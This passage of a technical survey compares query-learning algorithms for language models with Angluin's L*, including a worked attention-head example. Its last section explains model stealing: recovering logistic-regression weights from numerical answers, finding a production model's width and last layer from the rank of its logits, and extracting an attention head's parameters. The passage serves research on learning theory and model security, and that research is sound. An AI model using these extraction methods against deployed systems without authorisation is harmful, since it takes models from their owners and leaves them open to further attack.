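where V is the size of the vocabulary. At rank 500, the factor for the rank alone demands an error below about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. A higher rank does not help, because the permitted error shrinks much faster than the measured one. The guarantee therefore does not apply to OLMo2-1b as measured. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d altogether. Some dependence on T and V is unavoidable.

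The bound on the number of queries is just as impractical. For 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, rank 500 and a total variation distance of 0.1, it is about 5 × 10⁵¹, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Golowich and colleagues did, however, run a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that generates children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", the copy generated a story about a baby bear who was upset but "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The grammar is mostly right, but the story makes little sense. Samples like this show that the method can produce readable text, but they do not measure the distance between the copy and the original.

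### What the algorithms owe to L*

Kakade and colleagues call their algorithms "generalizations and robustifications" of L*. The description fits the algorithm for the exact oracle, because it makes a guess, finds a string on which the guess fails, and uses that string to extend the table. But it most closely resembles the learners for weighted automata from the 1990s, which had already replaced distinct rows with linearly independent ones.

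The algorithm for conditional samples has more in common with spectral learning. It takes a random sample of prefixes, estimates a matrix, computes its singular value decomposition and discards the small singular values, without searching for counterexamples. Kakade and colleagues credit the representation, which has one matrix for each symbol, to Herbert Jaeger's 2000 work on *observable operator models*, and they discuss Hsu and colleagues' method as a forerunner. They present a version of L* for conditional samples only in an appendix, as a possible starting point for the open problem.

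Liu and Moitra mention L* only to motivate the problem. Their solution depends on barycentric spanners and KL projection, neither of which comes from automata learning.

Golowich and colleagues cite Angluin only as an early example of learning with queries, but their algorithm is closer to L* than Liu and Moitra's is, because each failed prediction adds a suffix to the table. To prove that this process ends, they use the *elliptical potential lemma*, known from research on repeated decisions with uncertain rewards. According to the lemma, a learner can encounter only about d clearly new directions in a d-dimensional space. In L*, the process ends because the number of states is limited.

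The algorithm for exact probabilities therefore builds directly on L*. The later algorithms also use L*'s idea of comparing prefixes by what follows them, but most of their techniques for handling noise come from other sources.

### Query learning and model stealing

Security researchers study a similar problem called *model stealing*, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. Liu and Moitra highlight a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who found simple attacks on logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks that often work in practice. Numerical answers reveal a lot about a logistic regression model because the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the inputs. For n inputs, n + 1 suitable queries give an attacker enough linear equations to solve for all the weights, without an observation table.

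The softmax bottleneck also lets an attacker find a model's width. If the attacker collects enough vectors of next-token logits, the matrix they form normally has a rank equal to the width. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the width and the last layer of production language models from their answers. The rank of a Hankel matrix likewise gives the size of a hidden vector, but the logit matrix covers only one token ahead.

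In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), citing Angluin, describe learning with queries as a natural way to formalise model stealing. They prove that a learner can recover the parameters of a single attention head exactly by submitting sequences of vectors and receiving one number for each sequence. The parameters are a vector v, which determines the value of each input, and a matrix W, which determines how much attention each input receives.

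In one dimension, suppose v = 2 and W = 0.5. A single input gets all the attention, so the input 1 returns v = 2. For the sequence 2, 1, the head gives the first input a weight of 0.622 and returns 0.622 · 4 + 0.378 · 2 ≈ 3.245. The learner already knows v, so it can calculate the weight 0.622 from this output. The logarithm of 0.622/0.378 is 0.5, which is W. In d dimensions, the same method takes d queries for v and d² for W, or 4,160 in total if d is 64.

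The method also tolerates small errors in the answers under some further conditions. However, the learner must be able to submit arbitrary vectors, while the user of a language model can usually submit only tokens. The result does not extend to several attention heads without further assumptions, because different sets of parameters can then produce the same outputs. No number of queries can reveal which of these sets the model has, although a copy with any of them would behave identically.
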